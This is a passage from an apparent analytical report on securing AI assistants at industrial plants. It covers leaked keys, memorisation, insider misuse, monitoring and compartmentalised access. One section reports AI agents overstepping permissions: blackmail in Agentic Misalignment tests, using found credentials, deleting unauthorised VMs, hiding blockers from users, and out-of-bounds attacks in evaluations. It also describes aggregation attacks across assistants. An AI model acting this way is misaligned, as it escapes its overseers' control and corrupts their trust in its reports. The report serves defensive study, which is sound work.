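Eric Fourrier of GitGuardian said some of these models appeared to have been fine-tuned on data from Musk's other companies, SpaceX and Tesla. One model had "spacex" in its name. xAI did not respond to requests for comment, and KrebsOnSecurity reported no evidence that anyone had extracted company data. Anyone with the key could query the models, so what an outsider could have learned about SpaceX depended on how much of their training data the models would repeat.

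A site can cancel an exposed key within minutes of discovering the exposure. Discovering it is harder, because a request made with a stolen key can look like any other request. Cancelling the key also does nothing about records that someone has already copied.

### Recall from model weights

Language models can reproduce parts of their training text word for word. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues found that larger models memorise more, that a model is more likely to reproduce a passage it saw many times, and that it reproduces more of a passage when the prompt contains a longer piece of it. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 passages of training text from a version of ChatGPT with about $200 of queries.

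Fine-tuned models are closer to what a plant might build. *An Empirical Analysis of Memorization in Fine-tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues, 2022) found that the risk depends on which part of a model developers train. Training only the final layer left the data most vulnerable, while training small added modules, called adapters, was less risky. The study used models from the GPT-2 family, which are tiny by current standards, so its results don't give a leakage rate for a new model.

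A model fine-tuned on a plant's records would be more likely to memorise details that the records repeat. The vessel's 14 bar setting, for example, might appear in the trip list, the operating procedure, the training manual and ten years of test reports. Anyone who already had part of a document could use it to prompt the model for the rest.

An attacker who asks a model to recall a safety setting from its weights would have trouble knowing whether to believe the answer. A model that has not memorised the setting may still produce a plausible number, and one wrong digit could ruin an attack that depends on it. Recall from weights is therefore probably a less useful source of exact settings than a stolen index, although it might still reveal which safeguards a site has.

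Information that a model memorises in training is harder to control than records it retrieves. A retrieval system can check whether a contractor may see a record before fetching it, but it can't hide a memorised fact from the contractor while leaving it available to a safety engineer. Anyone who copies the model's weights can question the model for as long as they like without leaving any record at the plant. Nobody has publicly reported recovering a site's safety settings from a model. A site that keeps its private records out of training avoids the problem.

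### Running the model on site

Prompts stay off other companies' servers only if the site runs the model on its own hardware. Even then, someone has to check the configuration, because Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, also has a cloud mode that sends the processing elsewhere. Cost need not be a great obstacle for a plant, since the cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list for self-hosting is $6,950. However, Dragos considers self-hosting sensible for most teams only for their most sensitive work.

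A local model's server may still have internet access for updates, support or other tools, so information could leave through outbound requests. The table therefore separates connected local models from disconnected ones. In both arrangements, the assistant's data stores are also on site. "Disconnected" means that neither the server nor the devices people use with it can reach an outside network.

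| Route | Local model, connected server | Local model, disconnected system |
|---|---|---|
| Answer shown to the wrong person | Open | Open |
| Outbound request | Open unless the site blocks it | Closed |
| Company that runs the model | Closed | Closed |
| Exposed store or access key | Open | Open to people on site, or through copies that leave it |
| Recall from weights | Open if the site trained the model on its records | The same, for anyone who can question the model or copy it |

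Information can leave through the devices people use to open the assistant, because the interface, like the server, can make network requests. If an engineer opens the assistant on a laptop that is also connected to the internet, a flaw in the interface could cause it to send information out over that connection. A one-way network link that only lets data into the assistant's network can't prevent this, because the laptop's internet connection doesn't pass through the link.

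Running a model also makes the site responsible for the software around it, whereas Microsoft's customers didn't have to do anything about SearchLeak. SGLang, the program with the flaw that let an intruder into NEAR AI, is open source, so a plant could be running it too. If the plant's server is not connected to the internet, an attacker would have to reach the plant's network before exploiting such a flaw. But the site would have to bring in the fix by hand, and the server could easily go unpatched for months.

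Copies need the same attention as the original. Disconnecting a server is of limited help if the site copies the server's index to a company file server every night, or if a supplier takes a log home to investigate a fault. Volt Typhoon took diagrams from a company file server.

Disconnecting an assistant from the network is least effective against leaks through its ordinary on-screen answers, which anyone with an account can still read, copy by hand or photograph.

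## Misuse by insiders and by the assistant itself

Operators, engineers and contractors all need accounts on a plant assistant, and any of them could misuse one. Insiders could already copy drawings without an assistant, but an assistant lets them work out much faster what the drawings mean, and it may also show them records they could not have opened themselves.

### What an account on the assistant adds

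Suppose a contractor is about to remove a pressure sensor and wants to know which of the vessel's safeguards depend on it. Without an assistant, he would ask the control room for the trip list, an instrument engineer for the logic and perhaps the records office for a drawing. That could take days, and each of those people might ask why he wanted to know. Fu and Gabriel's assistant would probably answer in seconds, which helps an honest contractor but also lets a dishonest one skip most of the work and avoid the colleagues who might have become curious.

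The assistant also explains what it finds. Some employees, such as the IT staff who look after the file servers, have wide access but little engineering training. They could already copy the trip logic, but few could understand it without the assistant's help.

Which records a user can reach depends on whose permissions the software applies. Let U be the set of records the user may open and A the set the assistant's own account may open. A ∩ U is the set both may open.

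| Arrangement | What the user can reach |
|---|---|
| The assistant searches with its own account | A |
| The assistant searches with its own account but returns only what the user may open | A ∩ U |
| An AI agent works inside the user's logged-in session | U |

The first arrangement is the simplest to build because it needs only one account and one index, but it gives every user the assistant's access. Computer scientists call a program that lets less privileged users act with its authority a confused deputy, a term Norm Hardy coined in 1988.

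The last arrangement can arise without any decision by the site. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT* points out that an engineer may install an AI tool to automate reports, which gives the tool the same access as the engineer's session, including any control dashboards and remote-access portals. In one invented example, an engineer asks an agent to make a laptop run faster, and the agent deletes archived production records from a shared drive. The engineer had permission to delete those files, so no access check would have stopped the agent.

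A site might try to save effort by telling the model each user's role and letting it decide what to reveal. *OrgAccess* (Sanyal et al., 2025) tested this judgement with fictional employees who held various combinations of permissions. On the hardest cases, GPT-4.1 had an F1 score of 0.27, where 1 means no wrong decisions. Newer models would very likely do better, but an ordinary permission check before retrieval would still be more dependable.

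### Malice, carelessness and stolen accounts

The best-known malicious case in a control system long predates AI assistants. Vitek Boden spent about two years as site supervisor for Hunter Watertech, a contractor that installed computer controls at sewage pumping stations in Maroochy Shire, Australia. He resigned in December 1999 and applied for a job with the local council, which rejected him in January. *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* (Abrams and Weiss, 2008) describes the faults he then caused between February and April 2000. Pumps failed to run when they should have, alarms didn't reach the central computer, and 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel. A judge sentenced Boden to two years in prison in October 2001, and he lost his appeal the following March.

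Witnesses at the trial said that whoever was responsible knew the system better than even the council's technical staff were likely to. That knowledge also helped Boden avoid detection, because staff at first blamed installation errors. Police also found equipment and software from his former employer in his car, and Abrams and Weiss note that the council had no cyber-security defences at all. An assistant would have added little for Boden, who already knew much of the map, but it could add a lot for someone with the same grievance and far less experience, particularly if nobody closes a contractor's account when the contract ends.

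Carelessness is more common than deliberate misuse, and careless insiders are usually trying to get their work done. *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (Jo, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Samsung found three cases in which engineers in its semiconductor division had put sensitive material into ChatGPT. *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) reports that one employee uploaded confidential source code to get help with a faulty database, and another shared a whole meeting to get minutes. Those details come from the Korean press, since Samsung's own memo mentioned a leak without specifics. From 1 May, the company temporarily banned such tools on work computers in its consumer electronics division. It's unclear whether any other ChatGPT user saw the material.

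The second case involves CISA, whose guidance tells plant operators not to share sensitive data with AI models, especially those hosted by outside parties. On 27 January 2026, Politico reported that the agency's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The files were unclassified but marked "for official use only", and the uploads set off several automated warnings, according to SC Media's *CISA acting director reportedly uploaded sensitive documents to ChatGPT*.

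A CISA spokesperson told Hansen, a reporter at the trade outlet MeriTalk, that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that his use was "short-term and limited". CISA blocks the chatbot for most of its staff. The agency said he last used it in mid-July, which conflicts with Politico's report that some of the warnings came in the first week of August. In a letter of 5 February, Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked for a list of the documents, the findings of an internal review and whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove the files. On 27 February, Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) reported that Gottumukkala had moved to a post at the department's headquarters. The uploads were one of several controversies around him, so the move does not show that the department reached a finding about them.

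Neither case involved a plant assistant, but an engineer could easily do the same with one. If the approved assistant explains a trip poorly, she might paste its answer, with the settings and logic still in it, into a better public model. The CISA case also shows how exceptions can weaken controls, since the agency had a ban and working alarms but had exempted its own head.

An outsider with a stolen account has an insider's access. On 29 April 2021, intruders entered the network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US east coast, through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. They launched a ransomware attack on 7 May, and the company shut the pipeline for several days as a precaution and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. Those intruders wanted money. An intruder who wanted to understand a plant would normally have to search through unfamiliar folders, which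 can lead to detection, while asking an assistant why a turbine trips looks much more like ordinary work.

There are no publicly known cases of an insider misusing a plant assistant, or of an outsider doing so through a stolen account. This is only mildly reassuring, because few plants have had an assistant for long and companies seldom publish their internal investigations.

### When nobody asked for it

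An assistant that can choose its own actions might also go beyond its permissions without any attacker or dishonest user. Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic made this idea widely known in June 2025 with *Agentic Misalignment*. They gave 16 models from several developers control of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model read that an executive intended to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 used the affair to blackmail him in 96% of runs.

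In another scenario, more relevant to a plant, the company's plans conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions, and an outsider who shared that goal asked for confidential documents. Models from every developer leaked them at least sometimes. Instructions not to do such things made the behaviour less common but did not stop it.

The researchers designed these scenarios to leave the models few alternatives, and they made the compromising facts hard to miss. They knew of no real deployment where this had happened. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which its reasoning stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. All the models are now old, so the experiments are best read as history and as evidence that such behaviour is possible.

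*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines an "agentic insider threat" as an agent that passes every test before deployment and then acts against its operator's intent in use. The survey concludes that no test before deployment can detect such an agent, which is true by definition because an agent that failed a test would not count. This is a reason to keep monitoring an assistant after installation, but it does not show how common such agents are.

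Recent measurements concern a less dramatic problem, in which a model tries too hard to finish its task. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a coding agent, went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did. The company took real work sessions from its staff and had both models continue them from a certain point in a simulation. A monitor graded the results from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling monitoring or uploading credentials to an unapproved service. GPT-5.6 Sol reached that level more often than GPT-5.5, though OpenAI describes the absolute rate as low. No results reached level 4, which covers broader misaligned plans.

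The simulation was fairly realistic. When a model had to pick the real session out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. OpenAI also saw increases of similar size in actual use.

Its monitor's summaries describe particular sessions. In one, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. GPT-5.6 Sol could not find them, so it chose three others, stopped the work running on them and cleaned them up without asking. In another, the user had asked the model only to keep a remote job running. When the job could not read its files, the model searched hidden stores of saved credentials, copied some to the remote machine and restarted the job.

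OpenAI attributes much of this to eagerness and to the model reading its instructions as permission to do anything not clearly forbidden. While trying to answer an honest question, a plant assistant with that habit might fail to open a restricted trip list, then find an engineer's saved login and use it to get in.

OpenAI's next models did better in its own tests. One test, introduced after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, gives a model a difficult or impossible task to see whether it goes beyond the permitted target. OpenAI found that, without the safeguards used in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI also reported that Astra was significantly less likely to take excessive access or make unauthorised transactions in realistic workplace settings.

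A British test of the same model suggests the opposite. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI asked models to complete a cyber-security evaluation and recorded whether they attacked anything outside its bounds. Astra did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The whole environment was simulated, and AISI had switched off the filters that would normally block such activity. But it ran the test because AI systems had recently attacked real targets outside the bounds of similar evaluations.

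The two results are compatible because the tasks differ, and a model can learn restraint in one setting without showing it in another. A score of 0% on any one test is therefore poor evidence of how a model would behave in a plant, which neither test resembles.

OpenAI reported a further improvement in November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses these omissions as "blocker deception". Extra instructions in the company's coding product substantially reduce them. If an assistant at a plant couldn't open the current trip list and answered from last year's without saying so, it could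 give the night shift a wrong setting while following every access rule.

OpenAI has also become more open about failures. It says it once paused internal use of a long-running model after several incidents and turned those incidents into tests. In September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. No plant operator or vendor of plant assistants has published anything comparable.

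How much of this applies to an assistant depends mostly on its design. The model in Fu and Gabriel's current system runs no queries itself, so it has no tools to look for a saved login, whereas an agent that can run commands on an engineer's computer may have many.

### Permissions and logs

Limiting each answer to the user's own rights (A ∩ U) addresses the confused deputy problem, so a contractor with narrow rights cannot use the assistant to read the whole map. It does not stop an engineer from misusing records she needs for her job, or a thief with her password from using all her rights. It also relies on someone keeping those rights up to date. Boden had left Hunter Watertech before the attacks began, and in a case like his, a site most needs an administrator who removes accounts and recovers equipment on the employee's last day.

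CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to log an AI system under an identity distinct from any ordinary user or machine. If an agent works under an engineer's name, the log may show that she opened 400 records at three in the morning. An investigator then can't tell whether she asked for them or the agent fetched them on its own. A useful log entry records both the person who made the request and the AI that acted.

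The most important gap in that record is that it may not show who acted. When GPT-5.6 Sol used credentials it had found, another system could have logged the access under their owner's name, so a site also has to keep saved logins out of an agent's reach. A log also can't show whether an engineer or someone else with her password was using her computer.

The agencies also advise tracking how much data each device and identity sends out, and inspecting prompts and outputs for sensitive content. Inspection could catch an engineer pasting shutdown logic into a public chatbot, but it has to block the upload, because an alert afterward comes too late to keep the text private. Inspection also can't detect a photograph of a screen.

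A monitor can read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. In tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found that monitors with access to the reasoning performed substantially better than those that saw only actions and final answers. A plant that logs only questions and answers loses that advantage. The advantage may not last, since OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra stresses the need for auditing methods that examine more than the reasoning.

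### Alerts on unusual questions

Software could also flag anyone whose questions range much more widely than their job requires. The plant graph that Fu and Gabriel describe has 221,406 nodes, and one answer can return at most 150. Copying the whole graph would take at least 1,477 answers, and in practice many more because answers overlap. An engineer investigating a trip needs far fewer, so an attempt to copy the graph should stand out.

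Someone interested in only one machine would not stand out. In Fu and Gabriel's replay of a real trip, one trace was enough to find the conditions behind a protection signal. Alerts on breadth therefore protect the collection as a whole much better than any one safeguard in it. Someone who gathers information slowly is also harder to detect, because each day's questions look normal. OpenAI reached a similar view about long-running agents and now considers what a sequence of actions could lead to, as well as whether each action is allowed.

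False alarms are the larger practical difficulty. Imagine 200 users, a 1% chance each week that an honest user triggers an alert, and one real case of misuse every five years, which the system catches 80% of the time. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic is typical of rare events:

false alerts per year = 200 × 0.01 × 52 = 104

true alerts per year = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

About one alert in 650 would be real. The rest would be set off by people such as a safety engineer who has to ask about every safeguard on a unit for a hazard study, or a new employee learning the plant. Reviewers who see two false alarms a week for years will probably stop reading the alerts carefully. Comparing users with others in the same role, or checking for a matching work order, would remove many of the false alarms, but the work order check would also clear a malicious insider who had a genuine work order.

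### A second person's approval

A site can require a colleague to approve the most sensitive requests before the assistant answers. Of these measures, only this one restores a person who might ask why the information is needed. It also helps against a stolen account, because the thief would need to deceive or compromise a second employee.

A site can't require a second person's approval for every request. An operator who sees pressure rising can't wait for a supervisor to approve a question about the trip, and requiring that would put security ahead of safety. Approval suits large requests that are rarely urgent, such as exporting part of the graph or opening the list of weaknesses the site has not yet fixed. Two people can still collude, and a busy approver may accept whatever a trusted colleague sends. The approver should at least see exactly which records the request covers, since a written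 justification is easy to invent.

The software around an agent has to enforce the pause before a risky step. OpenAI trains its models to ask for confirmation before such steps when they use a computer, and it gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 0.98 out of 1 for financial transactions and 0.93 for confirmations in general. Those scores are good for a trained habit, but a check that fails a few times in a hundred isn't equivalent to requiring a second person's approval.

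### The cost of being watched

Many safety engineers would object to close monitoring of this kind. Plants depend on people asking awkward questions, and a technician who suspects that a trip is set too high may keep quiet if asking about it could put her on a list of suspects. There is some evidence of this effect. Penney (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance, although reading them was legal. Unlike Wikipedia readers, plant staff already expect their employer to keep records, but they also have more to lose, since the person reading the alert may also decide on their promotion.

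Monitoring can also make carelessness worse, because an engineer who feels watched on the plant assistant can switch to a chatbot on his phone that his employer can't see. Samsung's ban covered company computers, and Jo reports that the company had to ask staff separately not to upload its information from their own devices.

The objection is strong against alerts triggered by subject, because safety work involves the same subjects, but weaker against alerts triggered by bulk collection, which few honest questions resemble. A site could tell staff exactly what triggers a review, exempt questions about a person's own unit, and have a safety engineer make the first enquiry instead of a security officer. It could also count safety questions before and after monitoring begins. If technicians ask noticeably fewer, the monitoring may be keeping them from finding faults with the assistant's help.

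## Dividing the knowledge between users and assistants

A site can reduce access to its safety map by dividing the map into compartments that only certain users, assistants or tasks can reach. A stolen account or a successful prompt injection would then reveal one compartment instead of the whole map. Monitoring can catch someone misusing access, but it doesn't reduce how much they can reach.

### Three rules for sharing information

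Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, recommended least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs. This limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to check after a misuse. A contractor replacing one pressure sensor would get only that sensor's records. But the rule applies to each job separately, so a contractor who services every unit in turn could read most of the safety map within a year without ever having more access than each job required.

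The Bell-LaPadula model comes from military computing in the 1970s. Every record has a classification, such as secret, and a set of categories. Every user has a clearance and a list of categories they need to know. A user may read a record only if

clearance ≥ classification, and the record's categories ⊆ the user's categories

Another rule stops a program from copying what it has read into a file with a lower label. Together these rules keep the trip list from people whose work doesn't involve trips. But the model keeps no history, so someone cleared for both the alarm list and the trip list can always read both.

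Under the Chinese Wall policy, the files a user may read depend on which files she has already read. Brewer and Nash (*The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, 1989) based it on the rules for financial analysts, who must not advise a company while holding inside knowledge of its competitor. The software groups competitors' files into a conflict class and lets each analyst read only one company's files in each class. A new analyst can open any company's files. Once she has read Oil Company A's files, she can still open a bank's, but not Oil Company B's.

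This fits the aggregation problem best, because the harm from releasing one more record depends on what the reader already has. At a plant, two records would conflict if together they revealed something dangerous. Someone who had read which sensor the vessel's alarm uses could not then look up which sensor the trip uses, and so could not discover that both use the same one.

The policy needs some changes to work at a plant. *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised* (2024) recounts Lin's 1989 objection that conflicts of interest don't always fall into neat classes, since two readers may each have a conflict with an author but not with each other. Similarly, this week's maintenance schedule may be dangerous when combined with the trip logic of either of two units, even though the two sets of logic reveal nothing extra together. A site would need a list of dangerous pairs, but the list would miss any three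 records that are harmful only when all three are combined.

Staffing is harder to fix. Brewer and Nash proved that the policy needs at least as many people as there are sets of files in the largest conflict class. If five sets of records about one unit all conflict, the site needs five people to read them, and none of the five sees the whole unit. A night shift may have only two operators, who could read only two of the five sets between them.

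### What division gains

Suppose a site has five sets of safety documents, and any store it keeps them in has a 2% chance of a breach each year. With everything in one store, a breach exposes all five sets. With five independent stores, the chance that at least one leaks rises to

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

and the chance that all five leak in the same year falls to 0.02⁵, or about 1 in 310 million. The expected number of leaked sets is 0.1 a year either way.

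Let a be the harm from each leaked set, and b the extra harm from each pair that leaks together. Five sets make ten pairs, so the expected harm per year is

one store: 0.02 × (5a + 10b) = 0.1a + 0.2b

five stores: 5 × 0.02a + 10 × 0.02²b = 0.1a + 0.004b

If b is zero, dividing the knowledge has no benefit, and the site will have breaches in almost five times as many years. If the pairs matter, dividing it cuts the harm from them by a factor of 50.

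The calculation assumes that the stores fail independently. Suppose instead that half of each store's 2% comes from the chance that someone steals one administrator's account, which opens all five.

| Each year | One store | Five independent stores | Five stores, one administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that something leaks | 2% | 9.6% | 5.9% |
| Chance that everything leaks | 2% | About 1 in 310 million | 1% |
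| Expected sets leaked | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expected pairs leaked together | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.10 |

Most of the benefit of dividing the knowledge disappears if the five stores share an administrator or an encryption key, or if one assistant has permission to search all of them.

The benefit also shrinks over time, because safety records stay accurate for years and a thief can combine sets stolen at different times. Over ten years, each independent store has an 18% chance of leaking at least once. If everything stolen reaches the same group, that group can expect to hold about 0.33 pairs, compared with 1.83 from a single store, so the reduction is about fivefold rather than fiftyfold.

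Sites can divide the map in several ways, which differ in what the model receives and what it gives back.

| Design | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering before retrieval | Records this user may open | An answer based on those records |
| Separate assistants | Records for one unit or protection layer | An answer about that unit or layer |
| Access for one task | Records approved for the task, until it ends | Answers within the task's limits |
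| Broker | Whatever records the question needs | A conclusion, without the records |
| Separately tuned models | The question, sent to a model trained on permitted compartments | An answer from those compartments |

### Filtering before retrieval

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three ways to apply a user's rights to a document store. In metadata filtering, every passage carries a label listing who may read it, and the search skips passages the user may not read. This works in most stores, but a policy change requires rewriting many labels. Separate stores for each compartment give stronger isolation but require duplicating any record that two compartments need. The weakest option searches everything and removes forbidden passages afterwards, so one faulty filter can expose them. The same work uses metadata labels for most material, with a later filter as a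 backup, and separate stores for the most restricted class.

A graph needs more checks than a document store. A contractor may be allowed to look up a sensor, but the links from that sensor lead to the trip logic, which the contractor may not be allowed to see. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system called Retrieval Pivot that checks the user's permissions at every link it follows. According to the survey, access and privacy controls commonly reduce speed, usefulness or search quality.

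Permission to open a document may also be too broad. A maintenance note that the contractor needs could mention the 14 bar trip setting in passing. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes filters that recheck permissions before the text reaches the model and remove individual sensitive items.

All of this depends on correct labels. According to *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), some defences for graph retrieval still leak when 5% to 10% of the labels are wrong. If Fu and Gabriel's plant labelled every node of its graph separately, a 5% error rate would mean about 11,000 wrong labels. Software that infers what is confidential is also unreliable. The same survey cites a filter that caught only 74% of what it should have when users didn't name the project they were asking about. *ARBITER* (2025), which uses a local model to enforce users' roles, reached 85% accuracy,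 and its developers don't consider that good enough to deploy.

Even a perfect filter protects only the information that passes through it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that retrieval controls do not protect secrets in a model's standing instructions. A developer who pasted the trip list into those instructions to save a lookup would include it in the model's context for every user's question.

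### Separate assistants

A site could give each unit its own assistant, with its own index, account and administrator. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended sharing as few mechanisms as possible between users, because information could pass between them through anything they share. An altered manual in the boiler's index could then affect only answers about the boiler. A site could go further and divide by protection layer, with one assistant for alarms, another for trips and another for relief valves.

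Someone can get around this division by asking several assistants and combining their answers. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested this with 119 invented scenarios. Each assistant held a table that was harmless on its own, such as customer numbers with names, or customer numbers with purchases. An attacking model questioned the assistants in turn to work out something that no single table contained, such as the name of a customer who was worried about his heart. Other questions had the same structure but a legitimate purpose.

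| How the assistants decided whether to answer | Harmful combinations blocked | Legitimate combinations completed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoned about each question alone | 31–39% with two of the models | 64–76% |
| Also estimated what the questioner knew and wanted | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| Shared their histories and voted, with one vote enough to block | 86–90% | 66–70% |

The researchers gave the attacker a correct plan for each scenario, so a real attacker might do worse. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at telling harmful questions from legitimate ones. But at a plant, a safety engineer and an intruder can ask the same question, such as whether the alarm and the trip share a sensor, and differ only in identity and purpose. The voting method also requires the assistants to share what each user has asked, which creates a new store of data that the site has to protect.

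### Access for one task

A site can open records for a particular job and close them when it ends, instead of giving people permanent rights. A work order for the vessel's sensor might open that sensor's records from eight until noon on Tuesday. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, propose that an AI agent's authority should list the effects its task allows, including what it may read, what it may disclose and to whom. Someone grants this authority before the agent makes its plan, because a plan can require more access than the task does. For example, an agent could write the same report by analyzing records locally or by sending them to an outside analysis service. Wei and Xiong have specified this model but not yet measured it in use.

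Withdrawing access stops further reading, but it can't make the contractor forget what he read or recover his copies. Limits on each agent can also add up to more than the task should allow. In Wei and Xiong's example, two agents may each make one purchase, so they buy two. Two agents that may each fetch 100 records could likewise fetch 200 between them.

To prevent this, the software has to remember everything a task has already released. In a 1996 report for the US National Computer Security Center (*NCSC Technical Report*), Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues explain why simpler limits are awkward. They imagine 1,000 items that become sensitive once someone holds more than 300. Dividing the items into ten blocks and letting each user open three would keep everyone within the limit, but would also refuse people who had a good reason to see an item in a fourth block. Full protection needs a history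 of what each user has seen, which the researchers say had long seemed impossibly difficult to keep.

*FactGate* (Wu, 2026) shows that software can keep such a history for a restricted kind of database query. The system sets a budget for each approved task and counts the distinct facts released, including those released to helper agents. Asking for the same fact again uses no more of the budget. The system also counts the facts behind a summary, so an average of a million rows does not count as a single fact.

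In Wu's tests, FactGate took 22 to 144 times as long as a direct query. The accounting step took a median of 163 milliseconds with a history of a million facts, which would add little to the almost five seconds that Fu and Gabriel's assistant takes to respond. A bigger obstacle is that FactGate could handle only 55% of 40 test queries written by a language model, and it does not work on graphs of control logic. Each new task also gets a new budget, so an insider with a steady supply of work orders could still collect a great deal of information.

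### A broker that returns only a conclusion

Answering many questions requires the whole map, but the person asking needs only the result. If the contractor asks whether he can take the sensor out this afternoon, a broker could search every record and reply "No, speak to the shift safety engineer" without mentioning the alarm, the trip or their settings. Saltzer and Schroeder called this arrangement a protected subsystem. Only the subsystem's own programs can access the data directly, and everyone else has to go through a few fixed entry points.

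A broker could also let a site use a strong cloud model without sending it the plant's records. In *PlanTwin* (2026), a local gatekeeper gives an outside model only an abstract description to plan with. The gatekeeper scores each detail it reveals about an object, adds up the scores over the conversation, and blocks any detail that would push the total past the object's limit. *PlanTwin* describes this as a practical rule, not a mathematical guarantee.

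Even brief answers leak information. The contractor can infer from the "no" that something depends on the sensor, and a series of yes-or-no answers can eventually reveal a hidden number. Wu calculates that FactGate's default budget allows enough queries to recover a 64-bit value exactly, and refusals provide information too. Disguising the data is difficult at a plant. Brewer and Nash let analysts compare competitors' anonymized figures, but only when there was enough data to hide whose they were. If only one vessel on site runs at 10 bar, removing its name does little to hide which vessel it is.

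The broker still holds everything, so it has the same breach risk as the single store in the example. A broker built as ordinary code with fixed queries is safer than a model that reads documents, since an injected instruction could change the model's conclusion. Engineers would also find it harder to catch a wrong "yes" if they couldn't see the records behind it. Nobody has published the cost of running a broker at a plant, or how often its conclusions would be wrong.

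### A separately tuned model for each compartment

Some researchers put the divisions inside the model. *SecureLLM* (2024) trains a separate small adapter on each compartment's data and loads only the ones that match the user's permissions. The model answering a contractor has never been trained on the trip list, so no prompt can make it recall the list. A site with five compartments needs only five adapters to cover all 31 possible combinations of access.

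This separation can work well. *AdapterSwap* (2024) measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On documents from a restricted category, a Llama-2 model scored 2.4 with the right adapter and 15.2 without it. The documents were ordinary web pages, so the result doesn't show how well the method would protect a single safety setting.

Dividing knowledge works less well when a question spans compartments or a compartment is small. *SecureLLM* found that models have great difficulty combining knowledge from separate adapters, although its training methods helped. *DOMBA* (2024) reports that a separate model for each access level can be much less useful, because each has little data to learn from. But when *FlexOlmo* (2025) combined a model trained on public data with modules that other data owners had trained separately, performance improved by 41% on average. Users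 can leave out any module without retraining the rest, but they lose what it contributed.

*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes a system that uses a secret key to select an adapter, and acknowledges that the key controls which adapter is used but not what that adapter has learned. SecureLLM's developers argue that retrieval isn't enough when a model doesn't understand the logic of the subject. That may have been true for their task in 2024, but Fu and Gabriel's assistant explains trip logic with an ordinary model and retrieved records. For most plants, tuning a model on each compartment would add risk for little gain.

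### Inferring what no answer states

Under any of these designs, permitted answers can together reveal a hidden fact. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) calls this "composition" and identifies it as the kind of leak that step-by-step controls address least.

Suppose the vessel has two pressure sensors, north and south. The alarm uses one and the trip uses one, and an outsider considers every combination equally likely. Let S be whether they share a sensor. Mutual information, written I, measures how many bits of information one fact gives about another:

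I(alarm's sensor; S) = 0

I(trip's sensor; S) = 0

I(both sensors; S) = 1 bit

Someone who learns that the alarm uses the north sensor, and also learns which sensor the trip uses, can tell whether the two share a sensor, but neither fact reveals this alone. A filter that measured each answer separately would therefore find no leak. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) finds a similar problem in chains of agents, where every agent can stay within its own limit while the chain as a whole reveals much more.

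If the dangerous fact is a link between two records, Ashby and colleagues recommend storing the link in a separate table with tighter access. Their example is a company whose project names and client names are fairly open, while the list of which client pays for which project is restricted. A plant could keep its sensor list and trip list in ordinary compartments and restrict the table that connects them. This works only if people can't infer the link from other information. If the alarm assistant and the trip assistant both report an outage from nine to ten on Tuesday for sensor work, a reader can guess that the two records are linked.

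*Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026) suggests also refusing any fact that would let someone infer a forbidden one with high confidence. On the vessel, that would mean hiding the outage times, which operators need. Readers also use engineering knowledge and common sense that no database contains, so software can't find every inference. A site would do better to choose a few relationships that matter and ask its engineers to try to infer them from the permitted records.

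### The case for the whole picture

Hiding relationships is dangerous when the people running the plant need to know them. On 6 July 1988, a pump tripped on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and the night shift could not restart it. They knew that the standby pump was out of service for maintenance that had not begun, but apparently not that another crew had removed its relief valve under a separate permit. The public inquiry found it most likely that they started the standby pump, and that gas liquids leaked where the valve had been and exploded. The disaster killed 167 people.

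Macleod and Richardson, in *Piper Alpha*, explain that the suspended permits were in the safety office instead of the control room. Staff filed them by trade, not by location, so someone checking the pump's permits could easily have missed the valve's. The day shift mentioned the pump work at the handover but not the valve work. *Remembering Piper Alpha* (2013), by CCPS, an American engineering body for process safety, adds that the valve work was also missing from the control room and maintenance logs.

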